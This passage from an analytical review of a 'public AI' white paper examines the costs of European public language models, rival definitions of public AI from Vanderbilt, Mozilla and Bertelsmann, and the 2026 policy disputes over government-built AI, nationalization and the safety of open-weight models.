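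Tan and colleagues list separate publicly supported models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and say these efforts split Europe's public resources so finely that none had enough compute for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, the largest current attempt to pool those resources, brings together 20 European institutions and has more than ten million GPU hours on four large public systems. Tan and colleagues, several of whom work on European public models, still call the quality of its models "unremarkable" beside families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. At that point the project had released only smaller baseline models and had only recently received the extra computing time, so this judgment may not apply to its later models.

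Downloads show a similar gap, with one large exception. Swissinfo reported that Apertus had passed four million downloads in its first year, roughly 330,000 a month. In January 2026 alone, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had six million downloads. Pythia, an older model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000. But CLAP, which connects sound with text, had 14 million. It came from LAION, a nonprofit that trained its models on public supercomputers. LAION's openCLIP models, which connect images with text, each had one to two million.

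Download counts are a poor measure of use, as Swissinfo warns, because one developer may download a model many times and others may download it but never run it. Swissinfo's count of at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus is more informative, though much less impressive. Still, LAION's results are some of the best evidence for the white paper's program, particularly for horizontal platforms. Governments supplied computing time, and a community outside government decided what to build with it.

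### What ten million GPU hours would buy

The white paper gives no budget, which makes it hard to judge whether public services could compete with private ones. According to its appendix, the Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind Apertus, committed more than ten million GPU hours to models for science, education, health and other fields. The Utility's Zurich plan puts the price of running 24 GPUs for three months, or about 52,500 GPU hours, at $124,000, which is $2.36 an hour. At that rate, ten million hours would cost roughly $24 million.

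This is only a rough estimate. It uses the Zurich price for A100s, while the Swiss supercomputer has newer chips that would cost more to rent, and it leaves out salaries and data. But doubling the price would still give only $47 million, less than half of what Schneier and Sanders thought a single training run would cost. The white paper put the leading companies' spending in the "tens of billions" in 2024, and even $10 billion is more than 400 times the Swiss figure.

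Serving the public could soon cost more than training. If costs rose in proportion to use, a service like the Zurich one for 100,000 simultaneous users would cost about $20 million every year, nearly as much as the whole ten million GPU hours. The cost might be lower, since the Zurich credits lasted longer than planned, but a stronger model would probably need more hardware for each user.

Current AI, a nonprofit that launched at France's AI summit in early 2025 and wants to create a free public option for AI, is raising larger sums. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the nonprofit had more than $400 million in commitments, including €100 million from the French government, and had just started spending. Other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Current AI hopes to raise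 the total to $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year. That would pay for many projects the size of the Swiss one, but it would not be enough to compete with the largest companies across every use of AI.

The European Union is aiming higher, with a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. Mobilizing money is different from spending it, and AI that Europe pays for isn't necessarily public. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani argue that investment without public control "buys capacity that others will steer". As an example of what public money can achieve, they give Spain's ALIA, which offers open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, trained on a public supercomputer in Barcelona.

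Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said at the July release that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The white paper's claim is much more plausible if competing means offering a trustworthy service that some users, such as Ticino's migration office, prefer than if it means matching the best private models for everyone.

The white paper doesn't make clear whether the Network wants $20 million a year or $20 billion. With $20 million, it could pay to run existing open models for a modest number of people and adapt them to neglected languages. It would take something closer to $20 billion to give most citizens a realistic reason to leave a private chatbot, and they would still have to prefer the public one.

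## How was the paper received, and what do critics say?

Much of the early support for the white paper came from organizations where its authors worked. Public Knowledge, Nick Garcia's employer, hosts a copy. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center promoted it in August 2024 as the work of "SJ Klein and colleagues". According to Aspen Digital's *Future of AI Infrastructure*, Brandon Jackson presented the idea to developers and investors at a dinner that Aspen co-hosted. Two of the other authors work at Aspen.

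Aspen also published the most direct application of the definition, De Luca-Baratta's *Public AI in Canada's National AI Institutes* (2025). De Luca-Baratta studied the institutes that help Canadian companies turn AI research into products and found that many of their projects had a public mission and "many of the characteristics of public AI". But the Network meant its three features as minimum requirements, so a project with many of the characteristics could still fall short of the definition.

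The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, is a more independent reader. It devotes one paragraph of *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* to public AI. The agency cites the white paper for the claims that openness and democratic oversight help build trust, and that public AI directs the technology toward problems that markets often overlook. It defines public AI as systems that public institutions develop or support to serve societal goals, without using the white paper's three features.

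In May 2025 the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung listed the white paper among "influential reports and initiatives", together with work by Mozilla and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Bertelsmann's reviewers included Jackson and Jennifer Ding of Boundary Object Studio, where another of the white paper's authors works, so this praise isn't fully independent either.

Other institutions have mostly used later versions of the idea. The OECD's AI policy site carries Bertelsmann's definition, and a chapter from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites Mozilla's. The phrase "public AI" seems to have spread more widely than the Network's definition of it.

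### The definitions that followed

Vanderbilt and Mozilla published their own papers on public AI three days apart in late September 2024. The three groups already knew each other's work. The Network had cited Ganesh Sitaraman, who directs the Vanderbilt group, and mentioned a forthcoming Mozilla report, while Mozilla announced a joint workshop with Vanderbilt. Three similar papers in two months are therefore weaker evidence that the idea was spreading than they would be if the groups had worked independently.

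*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) defines public AI as layers of the AI stack that the government provides, owns and operates, together with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Besides requiring companies to treat customers equally, the rules could stop one company from controlling several connected layers and could restrict foreign ownership. This definition is stricter about ownership than the Network's, and it gives governments some power over the private systems that most people will keep using, which a public option alone can't do.

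Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) called for a "whole parallel AI ecosystem" that runs on non-commercial incentives and aims for public goods, public orientation and public use. Its examples of neglected work include detecting illegal mines and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. According to Bertelsmann's summary of the full report, Mozilla warned that public AI could come to depend too heavily on governments and their money. Bertelsmann replied that Mozilla hadn't proposed concrete ways to reduce existing dependencies, such as the one on commercial computing.

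Bertelsmann's own definition of public AI lists three characteristics. Public attributes include openness and accessibility. Public functions are the public goals that a system serves. Public control can mean oversight, funding or production by the public. Bertelsmann grades projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness" and does not require all three characteristics in full.

| Level | What it covers | Example | Public control, as Bertelsmann rates it |
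|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share | PyTorch | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Company platforms with a public purpose | Hugging Face | Low |
| 3 | Public computing centers | EU AI Factories | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Publicly provided components, such as datasets | Common Voice | High |
| 5 | Full systems on commercial computers | OLMo | Low, at least for computing |
| 6 | Full systems on public computers | ALIA | Moderate to high |

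A scale like this handles partial cases better than a pass-or-fail test. Llama gets some credit for its downloadable weights and loses some because Meta discloses little about the training data. The Public AI Inference Utility, which runs public models partly on donated commercial machines, would probably score near level 5. A government could decide how to improve such a project without first settling whether it counts as public AI.

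The order of the levels is odd, however. Bertelsmann says that stronger forms of publicness require public control, but OLMo has less of it than the AI Factories and still ranks above them. Common Voice gets a high rating for control even though Mozilla, a private organization, runs it. The levels seem to measure how much of the AI stack a project covers as well as how public it is, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean that citizens have more say.

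Bertelsmann also maps the white paper's three features onto its own. It puts public access and permanent public goods under attributes, and public accountability under both functions and control. This exposes a real problem with the Network's definition, because "accountability" has to cover both who controls a system and what the system is for. A parliament could have complete control over a model and use it for something trivial. Cominassi and Bani, writing in November 2026, treat control and purpose as separate questions, and add a third about who pays. (Cominassi was another of Bertelsmann's reviewers.)

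The largest practical disagreement is about whether public AI should include complete services. The Network wants public utilities that compete with private ones on price and quality. Bertelsmann says that public policy shouldn't aim to build infrastructure that competes with commercial systems. It would rather have the state coordinate universities, companies and nonprofits than own a full stack. But Bertelsmann also wants there to be at least one fully open-source model, with its data and code published, that comes close to the best proprietary ones. Such a model would be expensive, and it is hard to see how it could avoid competing with commercial systems.

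### What the Network's own members changed

Tan and colleagues presented four principles at a machine learning conference in 2026. These principles differ from the white paper's features, even where the names are the same.

- Public support means public money and infrastructure for running, adapting and deploying models, and for data, as well as for the initial training.
- Public access means that everyone can build, adapt and use competitive models. The white paper's criterion of a free or at-cost service is gone.
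- Public accountability means that institutions accountable to the public host and maintain the models. The list of such institutions includes governments, universities, public utilities and nonprofits.
- Private commitments are promises by companies about openness, safety and community control, which governments should encourage or require.

The change to accountability matters most. The principle no longer requires the public to have ultimate control, only that the right kind of institution, such as a nonprofit, be in charge. That makes the principle much easier to apply, but many nonprofits answer mainly to their boards and donors. The Inference Utility, which Tan founded, has a better claim to be public AI under the new wording than under the old.

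Public funding only partly makes up for dropping the requirement of permanence, because a government can end a funding program at the next budget. Voluntary private commitments are also a poor substitute, because companies can tighten their licenses at any time, as Tan and colleagues themselves complain.

### Staff and partnerships

Almost all the published criticism relevant to the white paper addresses other proposals. The closest to direct criticism is the World Economic Forum essay, whose writer was sympathetic and thanked the Network for help in understanding the idea, but said the campaigners "haven't done a great job" of explaining public AI to anyone but policy specialists and wished they had a better name. The writer also pointed out how little money was available in February 2025. The EU was reportedly providing $56 million for an open European model, less than a tenth of what the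 French company Mistral had raised in one funding round.

Lockwood called the Vanderbilt paper's assumptions about hiring its "most egregious problem". The paper had suggested that governments could build a more affordable staff who cared about the mission. Lockwood replied that affordable AI experts don't exist, and that governments would keep losing talent to companies unless they offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

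The Network's plans face the same difficulty recruiting staff, though its broader definition of public AI lets it recruit from more places. Swiss universities and a Spanish supercomputing center have hired people who could build large models, so the problem doesn't make the plans unworkable. But Lockwood predicted only incremental progress for governments that try to compete directly with the industry, and the gap between Apertus and the best company models is consistent with that. Bertelsmann takes the problem more seriously than most advocates do, and makes investment in talent one of its three core recommendations.

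Lockwood's other main objection was that the Vanderbilt paper ignored partnerships that already work. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation rely on contractors to run national supercomputing, and companies, universities and governments all contribute to open software such as PyTorch. A government that tried to build its own copy of everything would give up this help. This is a good objection to a plan for the government to own and operate the stack itself, but it applies much less to the Network, which accepts public-private partnerships.

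Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, by contrast, worried about too much partnership with companies. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), she was skeptical of NAIRR, the American research program, and Marketplace reported critics' warnings that such plans invest taxpayers' money in Big Tech. The interview came out four months before the white paper, but the Network later used NAIRR as an example of public compute. If a public program rents its computers from Amazon or Microsoft, it may help researchers while also strengthening the dominant companies. The Network's safeguard against funders taking control wouldn't stop a company from profiting as a supplier.

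### The 2026 dispute over government AI

On 31 May 2026, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled model at the frontier of AI, according to a summary by the AI model Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). Klein also wanted cheaper compute for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and guaranteed government purchases of AI that solves public problems. Most of this overlaps with the white paper, but the Network never said its models had to be at the frontier.

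Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished". He cited the failed launch of Healthcare.gov as a warning. He argued that the government would have to bid against the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, and that politicians would then fight over where to put the data centers and attach conditions about who could build them.

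These arguments are strong against Ezra Klein's frontier model but weaker against a service that hosts existing models or adapts them to neglected languages, because that service can be some months behind the frontier and needs far fewer chips. Nighohossian also grants that government is "pretty good at collecting and distributing data", and Lockwood praises its record with supercomputers. So two of the harshest critics accept that governments can do useful work on data and compute, where the white paper's plans are most conventional, and disagree with the paper mainly about models and complete services.

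Tan and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism, that public AI would be inefficient and prone to capture by special interests. They called it "a valid concern" and pointed to GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as evidence of what public institutions can achieve. But Hubble reached orbit years late with a flawed mirror, and none of these projects had to keep up with private rivals releasing a better version every few months. They also cited CERN, the European Research Council and W3C, the body that sets web standards, as institutions that resist capture. But these are research and standards organizations, and W3C's members include large technology companies.

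Their better reply is that governments already spend money on AI, mostly without getting much public control in return. They say they don't necessarily want to divert funds from other priorities, only to structure existing spending so that it serves the public better. This answers part of the complaint about waste, but it is a more modest program than the white paper's, because the money a ministry now spends on AI services is unlikely to pay for public investment at every layer.

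Nighohossian's point about political values is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide which sources a model relies on, and a government model's treatment of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* might depend on who was in power. The white paper requires public AI to match public goals and values, which makes the problem more pressing because an elected government will usually claim to speak for the public. Mozilla has the best answer, which is to support many independent projects so that neither companies nor governments can decide alone. But each project then gets less money, as happened with Europe's separate national models. It would be easier to make one large public model competitive, but a government could also capture it more easily.

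Other proposals that summer went beyond a public option. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own a 50% stake in the large AI companies through a wealth fund. According to Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public...* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI told Sanders that the public should have some equity but rejected 50%. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposed both full government ownership and partial stakes, arguing that officials would end up choosing which companies and technologies to support. He preferred broad taxes and general regulation.

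A public stake in an AI company is very different from public AI in the Network's sense. It might give the government votes on the company's board, but it wouldn't make the company's services free or at-cost. The two policies could even work against each other, because a wealth fund earns more when AI companies make large profits, and a successful public option would push those companies' prices down.

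Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, said there were better ways to reach the goals of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, though they didn't oppose it outright. By August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) had gone further, arguing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors gave up on them. The pair had originally proposed a public option that would develop AI alongside private companies, so critics who feared it would lead to nationalization now have some evidence from two of its earliest advocates. The white paper itself doesn't propose a takeover.

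### The left and AI safety

Criticism that names the white paper is hard to find on either the left or the right. The AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* addresses public-interest AI more generally, but its argument could apply to the paper. The lab objects to treating AI as inherently good, which makes wide adoption look like a benefit and anyone who asks about harm seem to be slowing progress. The Network takes harms seriously, and its idea of public control includes the power to refuse. But it starts from the view that societies should build AI, and it gives much more attention to how they should do so than to whether some of the money would do more good in ordinary schools or clinics. Tan and colleagues also overlook other uses for the money when they say that extra public investment in open-source AI is "very unlikely to hurt".

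AI safety researchers' views of the white paper are less clear. The Network expects public developers to set high standards for safe design because they aren't racing one another, and thinks governments could then make private companies follow those standards. Tan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that public developers will set high standards. They say that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research projects whose developers can't afford continuous testing and monitoring. They add that a developer has already made many of the decisions that affect safety by the time it publishes the weights.

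A public laboratory with a small budget could easily have the same problem. If it published its weights, it also could not withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, because the copies could not be recovered even with public ownership or a citizens' assembly. It could keep that control by offering the model only as a hosted service with private weights, but then other public projects could not adapt the model the way AI Singapore adapted Apertus.
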